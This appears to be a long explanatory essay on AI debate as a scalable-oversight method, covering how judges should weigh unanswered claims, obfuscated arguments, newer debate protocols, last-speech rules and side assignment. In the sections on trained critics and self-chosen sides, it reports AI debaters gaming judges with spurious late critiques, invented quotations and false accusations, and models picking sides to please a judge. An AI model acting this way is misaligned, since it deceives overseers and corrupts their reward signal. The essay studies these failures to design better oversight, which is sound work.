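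The judge is instructed to assume that an objection was probably good if the other debater conceded it. Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure this is not a correct description" of how she should reason. Challenging an objection is a gamble, since the whole debate then depends on it. Suppose the honest debater has a 90% chance of winning after conceding an objection and an 80% chance after challenging it. Conceding is the better choice, so the judge will assume the objection was probably good, even though she would have rejected it four times out of five.

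The dishonest debater has a similar reason to raise weak objections. If its chance of winning is 10%, it should try any objection that is more likely than that to succeed. The judge can't easily correct for any of this, because how she should interpret a concession depends on when debaters concede, which depends on how they expect her to interpret it.

### When silence is evidence

Probability theory makes it clearer what the judge needs to know. Suppose that, before the opponent replies, she gives a claim probability p of being true. Let d be the chance that the opponent challenges the claim if it is false, and f the chance that the opponent challenges it if it is true. The claim is true and unchallenged with probability p(1 − f), and false and unchallenged with probability (1 − p)(1 − d). By Bayes' rule, the probability that an unchallenged claim is true is therefore

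p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d))

Suppose half of 1,000 claims are true, and an opponent challenges 10% of the true ones and 95% of the false ones. That leaves 450 true claims and 25 false ones unchallenged, so an unchallenged claim is true about 95% of the time. If the opponent challenges only 20% of the false claims, 400 of them go unchallenged along with the 450 true ones, and the figure drops to 53%. The judge then learns almost nothing from the opponent's silence, although the transcript of any single debate may look the same in both cases.

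The table shows how likely an unchallenged claim is to be true for other starting points, with f at 10% throughout.

| Judge's initial probability | d = 95% | d = 50% | d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 94% | 91% |
| 50% | 95% | 64% | 53% |
| 5% | 49% | 9% | 6% |

The bottom row supports the qualified norm of the world championships. An implausible claim that even an excellent opponent leaves unanswered is still only about as likely as not to be true. A tech judge in effect assumes that d is 100%, so that no false claim goes unanswered. A truth judge who ignores concessions assumes that d and f are equal, so that silence carries no information.

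If false claims are challenged less often than true ones (d is lower than f), silence should even count against a claim. This might happen if a dishonest debater's claims are too tangled to attack, while an honest debater's plain ones are easy to quibble with. Silence is also weak evidence when an opponent objects to nearly everything. If d is 95% and f is 90%, a claim that had a 50% chance of being true has only a two-in-three chance after going unchallenged. OpenAI later deducted a small part of debaters' scores for continuing into another round, which should discourage idle challenges.

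Spreading works by reducing d. Suppose half of the 40 claims are false and the opponent has time to look at ten. If she picks ten at random and judges them as well as the first opponent above, on average only 56% of the claims she leaves unchallenged are true. Even if she could spot the false claims instantly and challenged only those, she would have time for just ten of the 20, and two-thirds of the unchallenged claims would be true. In both cases, the strong norm counts every unchallenged claim as true.

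A high d for each claim may not be enough to support a long argument. If a conclusion needs 20 claims to be true, and each is 95% likely to be true when nobody answers it, the chance that all 20 are true is only about a third, assuming the errors are independent.

### Flaws that nobody can find

A debater can also reduce d when the opponent has plenty of time. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes the obfuscated arguments problem, in which an argument is so large or complex that an honest opponent knows it is wrong but can't locate the flaw.

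Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two primes. Quick tests can show whether a number is prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that this one isn't. The dishonest debater argues that it is prime by claiming that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but if X is well chosen, the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number. The dishonest debater can keep splitting either range, and the honest debater can only guess where to look, so almost every range it picks contains no factors.

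The honest debater can also argue that a test shows the number isn't prime, and that there is a proof that the test is reliable. But the dishonest debater can give the same reply, that the proof must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge then sees two long arguments, each with an opponent who says it is flawed but can't say where.

The honest debater may be able to resolve this case by arguing that a mistake in the proof would be fairly easy to find, while a factor would be extremely hard to find. This is an argument about d. If the judge accepts it, the failure to find a mistake in the proof counts for much more than the failure to find a factor.

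This case is harder to make outside mathematics. Barnes and colleagues describe a physics problem about which of two pipes squirts water further, with Barnes arguing both sides. She believed that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, since otherwise a perpetual motion machine would be possible. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. An expert may distrust an argument because of intuition built by solving many problems, and that intuition is hard to convey to a lay judge in a debate.

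Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for such arguments. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim F:

1. Pick a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and that neither debater can settle.
2. Argue that A is true, and that if A is true then F is true.
3. Exactly one of these two steps is false. If A is true, the second step fails because F is false. If A is false, the first step fails, while the second counts as true by the rules of formal logic.
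4. Split each step again in the same way. There are now four steps, and the single false one is equally likely to be any of them.

After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 steps, and one of them is false. An opponent who challenges a step at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding it. Any step the judge checks will almost certainly be correct, which makes the dishonest debater look reliable even though the judge should not believe the argument as a whole.

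Barnes and Christiano thought they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They couldn't solve the problem by banning long arguments, because the honest arguments were often long too. In some of those, the judge had to be at least 99% sure of a small claim to side with the honest debater, and they thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

They had hoped that skilled debaters could guide a judge through arguments too large to write out. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if someone searching at random would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. This is possible if the argument is small enough to search, or robust enough that only many flaws could make it fail. They thought that many important decisions have no such argument behind them. Later researchers have worked on both kinds of argument.

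### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) takes the first route. One debater writes out all its reasoning in steps small enough for a human to judge, and the other can check every step and point to a bad one. A dishonest debater can't hide a flaw inside a large claim such as "there are no factors in this range", because it has to write out the steps behind that claim.

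"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that if a problem takes T steps to solve, an honest debater can win with roughly T log T steps of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed as T grows. In the paper's example, an AI system drafts a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions, and a human checks only a few disputed sentences. The result also covers human judgements that vary at random, and the main theorem for that case is formalised in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

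In the formula, this makes d close to 100%, because looking for a flaw takes the opponent about as much work as solving the problem. But the debater has to produce the whole human-readable argument first. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out, that argument may be far too long to write even if the AI system's own reasoning is short. If a system reaches an answer in a thousand steps using concepts it has learned from data, the version for humans would take a million steps if its length grows with the square of that number, or a billion if it grows with the cube.

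### Making the claimant find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) takes the second route. Its protocol reverses the usual effect of silence, because the debater who made the argument loses if neither debater can find the flaw. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
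2. Alice breaks the question into smaller claims that would support her answer.
3. Bob gives probabilities for these claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice chooses one claim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat this until the claim is small enough for a human to judge. Alice earns points by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors, and the points depend on the size of each error.

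Suppose Alice makes ten claims that must all be true for her argument to hold, but one is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each claim a 90% chance of being true. He is then certain that the argument fails without saying where. If Alice picks a claim, it will probably be true, but Bob's estimate was off by only ten percentage points, so she gains little. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to about one percentage point.

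They compare this with reviewing computer code. Reviewers often can't find a bug, but they can say which parts look risky and ask for tests. If a programmer hides a bug so well that she can't find it herself, she can't convincingly object when the reviewer stays doubtful.

The weakness is that a dishonest Bob can do the same to an honest Alice. If all ten of her claims are true, he can still say that one of them is false, and she can show only that he was off by ten percentage points on any one claim. The protocol can't distinguish these cases, so it rejects both. An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each claim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. For ten claims that must all hold, ρ is 10. If two thirds of all studies support a drug and the conclusion is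 only that a majority do, ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

They prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win if she knows the answer to every smaller claim that comes up. They also prove that for any lying prover, some honest estimator wins on average with computing power comparable to the prover's. "Comparable" here includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims per round. For ten claims this is about a billion, so q has to be small.

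The result has other limits. It covers average payoffs over many questions and doesn't guarantee the right verdict on each one. Alice has to fix her strategy first so that Bob can adapt to it, which in training would mean updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. The proof gives a procedure for constructing a good estimator, but the procedure requires the correct answers, so the proof doesn't show that ordinary training would find one. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability. Chen, Li and Xun, three of the paper's authors, found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

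There is little experimental evidence on the protocol so far. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou built what they describe as the first full implementation, training language models on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They took care to match the rewards to the theory but still report misaligned incentives.

### Rejecting arguments that are too fragile

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced this protocol with a simpler one. Alice again breaks her claim into smaller ones and states which of them are true. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or pick one of the smaller claims for the next round.

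Suppose Alice claims that most papers in a field, two thirds of them, support some statistical assumption. If no majority does, she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting it. Bob then has at least a one in four chance of catching a false claim by picking one of her supporting papers at random. If the judge can check each paper directly, Bob will catch her lying about 94% of the time with ten such picks.

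But if Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption, she loses her majority if just one of those 50 doesn't. Each random pick has only a one in 50 chance of landing on that paper, and ten picks would catch her less than a fifth of the time. So Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error, and Alice has to find a better argument or lose.

For more complicated arguments, Bob solves an optimisation problem to decide how often to pick each claim. He only needs to know how the conclusion depends on the claims, not which ones are false. This is a big improvement for the question of silence, because the structure of the argument gives a minimum value for d, so the judge no longer has to guess how good the opponent is at finding flaws.

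Each further layer of claims makes a lie harder to catch. With k layers, Bob's chance of catching it in a single debate is at least 1 in ρ^k. For three layers of majority votes like the first one, this minimum is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions would give a 95% chance of catching a lie. With 99 papers or claims in each vote, checking everything would take about 970,000 judgements.

Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one applies to every question, and each debater's best strategy is to be honest whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. *How to avoid debate*, a related paper from July 2026, presents a method that needs no opponent. Li and colleagues describe it as covering calculations that tolerate a small share of wrong answers.

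These theorems assume the human answers the final small question correctly, so they don't protect against a judge who gets it wrong. They also don't cover true claims supported only by fragile arguments, such as a long proof in which every line has to hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling mathematical claims separately, by requiring proofs that a computer can check, and keeping debate for less precise evidence. This seems sensible because a proof checker goes through every line and doesn't rely on an opponent's silence, but it doesn't help with a chain of 20 historical inferences.

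### What to check before crediting silence

Before accepting an unanswered claim as true, a judge should check that the opponent had a real opportunity to object. The opponent needs enough space to answer all the claims that matter, and each claim must be clear and complete enough to attack. If the rules let a debater win by attacking one claim, the judge shouldn't treat the others as conceded. The opponent must also gain by challenging false claims and lose something by challenging true ones. The OpenAI rules didn't meet this standard, because an honest debater could do better by conceding a bad objection than by fighting it.

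The opponent must also be able to find the flaw if there is one, and the judge usually can't tell from the transcript whether the opponent could. She can look at how the conclusion depends on the argument's steps. A few random checks that find nothing are good evidence if the conclusion would survive several errors, but almost no evidence if one error among a thousand steps would ruin it. In the second case, she should treat the conclusion as unproven but not false. She should also start from her initial estimate of how plausible the claim was, and raise it after the opponent's silence only as far as the opponent's ability justifies.

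Developers can measure that ability by using test debates with known answers to estimate how often opponents challenge false claims (d) and true ones (f). They would have to repeat the measurement throughout training, because a debater trained to win will learn which kinds of false claim its opponent tends to miss.

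## May a debater save an argument for the last speech?

An unanswered claim is worth something only if the other side had a chance to answer it. Nobody can answer a claim made in the last speech, so a debater with a weak argument does best to save it until then.

Suppose Alice correctly says that 47 of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 3 or 5. She adds the 33 multiples of 3 to the 20 multiples of 5, then subtracts the six multiples of 15 because both counts include them. Bob, who wins if the judge rejects her answer, says in his first speech that her working looks fine. In the last speech, he says that Alice counted the multiples of 15 twice, so she should have subtracted them twice, and the answer is 41.

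This sounds plausible at first. If the debate weren't over, Alice could refute it by trying Bob's method on the numbers up to 15. His method gives six multiples, but there are obviously seven (3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12 and 15).

In the formula for unanswered claims, d and f are now both zero, because the opponent can't challenge anything, true or false. The judge should believe Bob's claim exactly as much as she would have if Alice had taken no part in the debate. If she follows the strong tournament norm and counts the claim as true, she gives it credit for surviving a challenge that Alice had no chance to make.

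Honest and dishonest debaters both gain from saving an objection for the last speech, when nobody can answer it. A true objection might convince the judge 90% of the time if unanswered and 85% if answered, while a false one might convince her 60% of the time if unanswered and 10% if answered. Waiting helps the false objection far more, but training debaters to win would teach both to wait. The judge therefore can't identify a dishonest debater by timing alone, and she learns less from the early speeches than she should.

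### How tournaments limit the last speech

In policy debate, rebuttals may only address arguments already raised in the constructive speeches. The affirmative opens the constructives and the negative opens the rebuttals, so the affirmative speaks both first and last. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* links this to the affirmative's burden of proving its case. In the middle of the round, however, the affirmative is at a disadvantage because the negative gives the last constructive and the first rebuttal in a row. In college debate, a single affirmative speaker then has six minutes to answer 15 minutes of argument.

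In British Parliamentary debate, the last two speakers, called whips, are supposed to sum up. The original 2015 manual of the World Universities Debating Championships forbids the opposition whip, who speaks last, to add new arguments, since nobody can respond. The government whip, who speaks just before, is allowed to add some, but judges give them limited weight.

The manual counts something as a new argument if it is an entirely new reason to act, a claim that some new thing will happen, or a new moral claim. Whips may still offer new examples, new explanations of earlier arguments, and rebuttal. Bob's claim about the multiples of 15 looks permissible by this list because it rebuts Alice's sum. The manual's advice for borderline cases works better here. The judge asks whether the claim opens a new issue, or a new way of winning an old one, that the other side has little or no ability to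 answer.

Opponents can also interrupt the last speaker. Between the first and sixth minutes of any speech, they may offer a point of up to 15 seconds, which is about long enough for Alice to mention the seven multiples. But the speaker chooses which points to accept, and nobody may offer one in the last minute, so a strategic whip would save the bad argument until then.

### The judge has to enforce the ban

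For most rules of argument, the debaters are responsible for objecting to violations. When a new argument appears in the last speech, the opponent has no speech left in which to object, so the judge has to disregard it on her own initiative. This is a mild form of intervention, because it depends more on her notes of the debate than on her opinion of the topic.

Sometimes the judge also needs to understand the topic. Bob might say early on that he has "some concerns about the overlap" and explain at the end that Alice should have subtracted it twice. The judge must then decide whether the explanation is a new argument or a fuller version of the old one. The manual lets whips use anything that the other side could reasonably have understood from the earlier speech. Alice couldn't have known what to refute from a vague remark about overlap, so a judge who follows the arithmetic should treat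 the explanation as new. A judge who doesn't follow it may be fooled into allowing it, and a debater trained to win would learn to make vague remarks early so that it could add the real arguments at the end.

Under the manual, judges should ignore a new argument but not penalise it further. That is fair to a nervous student, but it gives an AI debater almost nothing to lose by cheating. If the judge overlooks one late argument in ten, a critic with nothing else to say should always try one. A penalty would discourage this, but also discourage an honest critic who has only just noticed a real mistake.

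The two activities differ most in that last case. Suppose Alice had forgotten to subtract anything and answered 53, and Bob pointed this out only in his final speech. A tournament judge ignores him and loses nothing she cares about, but a judge who wants the truth would lose the correct answer by ignoring him, and would do better to let Alice reply.

### Critics that learned to wait

AI critics have learned in training to save arguments for the last speech. Lennie Wells and Joan Velja studied this behaviour in "Building an Empirical Science of AI Debate", a 2026 project at MATS, a research training programme in AI safety. In their protocol, a language model solves a competition maths problem, a second copy of the model criticises the solution, and a judge, in some runs a much smaller model, decides whether the solution is valid. In a longer version, the proposer replies to the critic and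 the critic speaks again. The copies train by self-play on the judge's verdicts, and the critic speaks last in both versions.

In the longer version, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and then condemn it in the final turn. These late attacks were mostly harsh language with no real error behind it, and the judge came to reject more and more correct solutions. "Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety" describes critics as withholding their "most valuable critique", which overstates the value of these attacks.

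The solutions still became more accurate during training, perhaps because even a badly misled judge was slightly more likely to favor a correct one. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) likewise say that accuracy rose in this project while the critic exploited the judge with spurious critiques. They add that the model could already solve most of these problems before training, and they think this is why Wells and Velja restricted how long it could reason. The published curves also come from a single random seed, so they are better evidence that critics can learn this trick than of how often they will.

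The critic made the same kind of baseless attack in the short version, where it speaks only once. A ban on new arguments wouldn't stop that, because the critic's only speech can't be late. The ban would help somewhat in the long version, since the critic would have to attack in its first turn, while the proposer could still answer. But the critic would still have a reason to attack correct solutions, because it is never rewarded for agreeing. Wells and Velja blamed this incentive as well as the speaking order. They suggested penalizing the critic heavily if the proposer can show that its criticism is spurious, and having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

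### Giving the proposer the last word

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tried the simplest change, ending the debate after the proposer's reply. They trained one model to play both Alice, who solves a maths problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. A weaker model judged each debate eight times. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

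Early experiments with the ordinary judge found no advantage in giving Alice a reply. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. With this weaker judge, the reply helped a lot. The judge's verdicts stayed more reliable during training, and Alice's solutions became almost as accurate as those she learned to give under the ordinary judge without a reply.

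The transcripts suggest why. When Bob spoke last to the weakened judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution, falsely accused her of misreading the problem and wrote in capital letters, and the judge often believed him. When Alice could answer, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, though she also used capitals and made accusations. The experiment can't separate the benefit of speaking last from the benefit of speaking twice, because it had no version in which Bob answered Alice's reply.

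Length, as well as order, affected the results. In early runs with no word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left Bob less room to explain a subtle mistake.

Two experiments without training gave more mixed results. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many solutions, critiques and replies and selecting the ones most likely to win. Adding a reply after the critique made the selected solutions more accurate on programming problems and visual puzzles but less accurate on formal proofs. The main experiments used only 28 questions. This method is cheaper than training, but every extra turn multiplies the number of calls to the debating model. With 50 solutions to a question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each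 critique, a single question took about 52,500 calls and cost around $500.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed the rebuttals from debates about code and logic puzzles and found no measurable change in the judge's performance. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening position. This doesn't contradict Kenton and colleagues, because these debaters weren't trained against the judge and so had never learned to save a false accusation for the end. For such debaters, the simplest solution is to leave out the late speeches.

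### Borrowing the structure of policy debate

"Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety", a LessWrong post, responds to the MATS project with a larger change. Its author, who debated for three years in high school, proposes adopting policy debate's constructive speeches, cross-examinations and rebuttals, along with the ban on new arguments and the reversed order. A separate AI agent could play each speaker, and a text limit could replace the clock.

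Reversing the order only moves the advantage to the other side. In the example, Alice would now speak last and could refute Bob's claim that the answer is 41. But suppose again that she had answered 53. Bob correctly objects that she counted the multiples of 15 twice. In the last speech, she replies that each is a multiple of both 3 and 5, so it should count twice. Bob can't reply that each is still only one number, and the ban doesn't help him, because Alice is answering his objection.

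Who should speak last depends on which of the judge's mistakes is worse. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong solution teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. This is a reason to let the critic speak last, although the MATS critics show the risk of doing so when the judge is easily bullied.

Ethan Elasky, a former debater, replied to the post with several other remedies. He would have each side set out its full case in its first speech, after which any argument must respond directly to something new. Bob would have to mention the multiples of 15 in his first speech, or the judge would ignore the point. If Alice then made a new mistake while defending herself, such as saying that there are seven multiples of 15 up to 100, he could still attack it at the end. This rule is more precise than a ban on everything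 new, and developers can train or instruct a model to enforce it.

A debater can only give a full opening case if it is short enough to write down. In the prime-counting game, Alice could never list every count for a very large range in an opening speech, but she can give two at a time. Elasky notes that requiring full opening cases restricts debate to a class of problems called MA, roughly those where one player can write out a proof that a fast checker can verify using random numbers. Debate with perfect players was supposed to solve a much wider class, PSPACE. He cites Beth Barnes's view that people may still use the restricted kind in practice at first.

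For debates that narrow to successively smaller claims, he tentatively suggests requiring each new argument to address the claim then in dispute. Once Alice and Bob have narrowed their debate to whether 91 is prime, Bob could no longer question the count for some other range. The rule fits such debates well, but it is less necessary in them because the judge can check the last claim herself.

Another remedy is to let either debater give up a little of its reward for another round. If both want one, one of them is chosen at random to give up the reward. Elasky takes this from a mechanism that Barnes and Christiano introduced in 2020. Suppose that after Bob's last-minute claim Alice has a 40% chance of winning, that a reply would raise it to 90%, and that the reward she would give up is worth five percentage points. She should ask for the round. If her answer were wrong and a reply would only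 raise her chance from 10% to 12%, she should let the debate end. The debate therefore continues while either debater has a useful reply, which is close to the stopping rule in the holiday debate.

But Bob can make false claims just to cost Alice money, and a dishonest debater will also pay for another round if it expects its next lie to work. The judge also has to read the extra rounds. If there is a maximum number of rounds, a debater can still save an argument for the last one.

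Elasky also suggests that the two sides speak at the same time, as in the rules of Barnes and colleagues, who worried about advantages from moving first or last. Neither side can then tailor its final speech to the other's. But Bob can still save his claim about the multiples of 15 for his final speech, and Alice can't answer it because she writes hers without seeing his. Elasky accepts that simultaneous speeches would still reward holding arguments back unless there were also a rule against late arguments. They also reduce engagement somewhat, because nobody replies to the final speeches.

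### More rules and more roles

David Africa, a former champion debater who also replied to the post, objected more generally that extra roles and rules make the two sides less alike. This could weaken self-play and make the game harder to analyse, so he argued that each addition needs a good reason. The author accepted that training might distort a borrowed format and proposed comparing it with a simpler protocol.

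Some evidence supports caution about unequal roles. Guan and Hou found that their trained provers and estimators, whose roles are very different, settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. But their experiment doesn't show that the difference in roles caused this, and Kenton and colleagues got a single model to learn two unequal roles. They cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep training stable, and the model took longer to reach its best accuracy.

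On this evidence, policy debate's full set of speeches is an elaborate way to solve one problem. Elasky's limit on late arguments is the part most worth borrowing, because it applies equally to both sides and removes most of the reason to wait. It should come with a chance to reply, even if that costs extra, so that the judge doesn't have to ignore a real mistake because someone found it late. Simultaneous speeches are a reasonable addition where neither side needs to see the other's answer first. Reversing the speaking order is the weakest remedy on its own, though it might be worth trying where a critic regularly fools the judge and the proposer's replies are mostly honest.

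## Should debaters be assigned the side they argue?

Tournaments assign each team a side, which also sets the speaking order, without asking the debaters what they believe. One reason is that a debate needs teams on both sides. If everyone could choose, a motion to break up large technology companies might attract forty teams in favour and six against. Another reason is fairness, since one side is often easier to argue. British Parliamentary tournaments draw sides at random and policy debate has every team argue both, which spreads the advantage among teams. Teachers also value assigned sides because a student who has to defend a view she dislikes must look for the best reasons behind it.

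Critics have long complained that assigning sides trains people to argue for things they don't believe. Theodore Roosevelt wrote in his 1913 autobiography that he had no sympathy with such contests. He wanted colleges to turn out people with strong convictions rather than people who could argue for right or wrong as it suited them. The usual defence is that everyone in the room knows the sides were assigned, so nobody is deceived.

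### What arguing a side does to belief

In his complaint, Roosevelt assumes that debaters keep their own opinions while they argue against them. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele tested this in *Self-Persuasion* (2022) at four British Parliamentary tournaments, two in person and two online. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries on 19 motions. The tournaments drew sides at random, so debaters on both sides should have held the same beliefs on average beforehand, and a baseline survey confirmed this.

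The researchers surveyed the debaters again after their 15 minutes of preparation, just before the first speech, and once more after the debate. They asked how likely certain claims were to be true, each of which would be convenient for one side. For a motion regretting free movement in the EU, one claim was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area. Debaters also estimated the chance that the side in favour would win most of the debates in other rooms. Accurate answers to both kinds of question improved their chance of a cash prize. The debaters also divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

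| Gap between the two sides | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in convenient facts | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence in the side in favour | 5.9 points | 7.9 points (online only) |
| Donation, on a nine-step scale | 0.1 steps (not significant) | 0.2 steps |

After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters assigned to opposite sides differed by seven percentage points on questions of fact. On a common scale, that is only about 30% of the average effect in laboratory studies, but it is larger than the 4.6-point gap associated with the debaters' political leanings. Listening to the other side for an hour didn't reliably close the gap, although debaters could list more opposing arguments afterwards. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. In the online tournaments, about four fifths of the after-debate gap on facts remained the next day. More experienced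 debaters shifted about half as much on facts, but just as much in their confidence.

Over a weekend, at least, the debaters came to believe their assigned side a little, rather than becoming the cynics Roosevelt feared. In AI debate experiments with human debaters, someone told to defend a wrong answer may likewise become partly sincere about it, and that sincerity might help them argue for it. Schwardmann and colleagues have weak evidence that it does. Debaters whose earlier beliefs happened to fit their assigned side earned slightly higher speaker scores, but the result was only marginally significant.

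### What the judge learns from a choice

In the 2018 proposal for AI debate, each system picks its own answer, and both may pick the same one. In their experiments, however, Irving and colleagues assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie. If players chose their own answers, they might tell the truth simply because they were inclined to, which would reveal little about a machine trained to win. But if an honest player can beat any liar, a system trained to win should learn to be honest. Most later experimenters have also assigned one debater the wrong answer.

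The design affects what the judge can infer before hearing any arguments. If a coin flip decides which of two answers a consultant defends, the side it takes is no evidence that the answer is correct. In a debate with assigned sides, both answers always have a defender, so the judge again starts at even odds and has to rely entirely on the arguments. But she is certain to hear someone attack the wrong answer.

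When debaters choose which side to argue, their choices are evidence about which answer is right. Suppose two debaters each pick the right one of two answers 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on the right answer in 64% of cases and on the wrong one in 4%, so when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time. The judge needs to hear a debate only in the 32% of cases where they disagree.

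But AI debaters are usually copies of one model, which tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case they always agree, so their agreement is right only 80% of the time and neither challenges the errors in the other 20%. The zero-sum reward helps only if Bob recognizes the error, because he can then win by disagreeing.

In *Open consultancy* (2024), Fabien Roger goes further and proposes removing the opponent. He argues that developers can let even an AI system that may be plotting against them choose what to argue for, as long as they train it to give the most convincing answers and justifications it can. The debate researcher Akbir Khan objected that a judge without expertise will struggle to tell truth from lies this way. Khan said he could produce plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational. A judge might accept either argument on its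 own but would have to compare them after hearing both.

### Letting the adviser pick the answer

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind compared these designs in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and gave each question two possible answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater and consultant. It also judged, as did three weaker models, Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B. In three datasets, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see. In five others, which covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, the judge saw everything the debaters did. The last dataset used images.

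With assigned sides, judges were more accurate after a three-round debate than after consultancy on every type of task. Consultancy is a fairly easy baseline to beat because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, and a judge answering alone is harder to beat. When an article was hidden from the judges, debate helped all of them except Gemma 7B, the weakest, compared with answering alone, but every judge did better still when it read the article itself. On text questions with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made the other two judges less accurate. Debate made no significant difference on image questions.

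Most changes to the format hardly mattered. Accuracy was about the same with one round or three, and whether the debaters spoke in turn or at the same time. Asking the judge to reason step by step either made no difference or did harm. The researchers also read 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of the 12 about formal logic, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw. In six of the 12 about common misconceptions, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater read it in a way that suited its answer.

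Every debating model was more persuasive when it argued for the correct answer, but this advantage didn't clearly grow as the debaters got stronger. Stronger debaters still led to somewhat more accurate verdicts, mainly on questions where the article was hidden.

To study free choice, the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, then selected the finished debates and consultancies in which it had argued for the answer it gave. They called these "open" debate and "open" consultancy. The model's own answer was right for 88% of the questions with articles, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images.

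The judges believed an open consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they sided with the model a little less often when it was right, but rejected its answer much more often when it was wrong. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference well. On the questions with articles, accuracy was higher for open consultancy, where a judge could do well just by trusting a consultant that was usually right.

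This matters for training because a developer who compares only the judge's accuracy could choose the worse training signal. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that the model is right 84% of the time and the judge always believes the consultant. The judge is then also right 84% of the time, but wrong answers earn as much reward as right ones, so training doesn't favour the truth. Now suppose that in debate the judge accepts 85% of the model's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. The judge's accuracy falls to about 79%, but right answers now earn considerably more reward on average than wrong ones.

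Kenton and colleagues also found that a consultant fooled judges more often when it chose the wrong answer itself than when it was assigned one. They attribute this to models choosing wrong answers mostly on hard questions, whereas random assignment produces them on easy and hard questions alike. If that's right, experiments that assign models wrong answers to defend overstate how well judges will catch a system's own mistakes.

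An important limitation of the "open" results is that no model chose a side in order to win. The results also don't cover debates in which both sides may give the same answer. Kenton and colleagues left that design, the closest to the 2018 proposal, for future work.

### Choosing what the judge wants to hear

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked models to choose a side with winning in mind. They used moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. To measure a model's prior belief, they asked it each question several times and took its most common answer. They then reworded the questions and dropped those on which any of the four models changed its answer, which left 145 of the original 300.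 Consistent answers are a modest standard for calling something a belief, and the researchers call their own method relatively weak.

Before a debate or consultancy, each model read a description of the judge and chose a side. The researchers had written each description to clash with the model's belief. If a model put duty ahead of retribution, for instance, the judge might be a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. All four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) abandoned their earlier position far more often after reading such a description than without one. Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, and the two OpenAI models in debate.

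When debaters choose their own sides, the judge can learn from their agreement only if they chose the answer because they thought it was true. If both know what she believes and are trying to win, they may agree on her mistaken answer and give her better arguments for it. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, debaters who knew the judge's beliefs did no visible harm, but one of them had to argue against those beliefs. A sensible precaution is to make each system commit to an answer before it receives any information about the judge.

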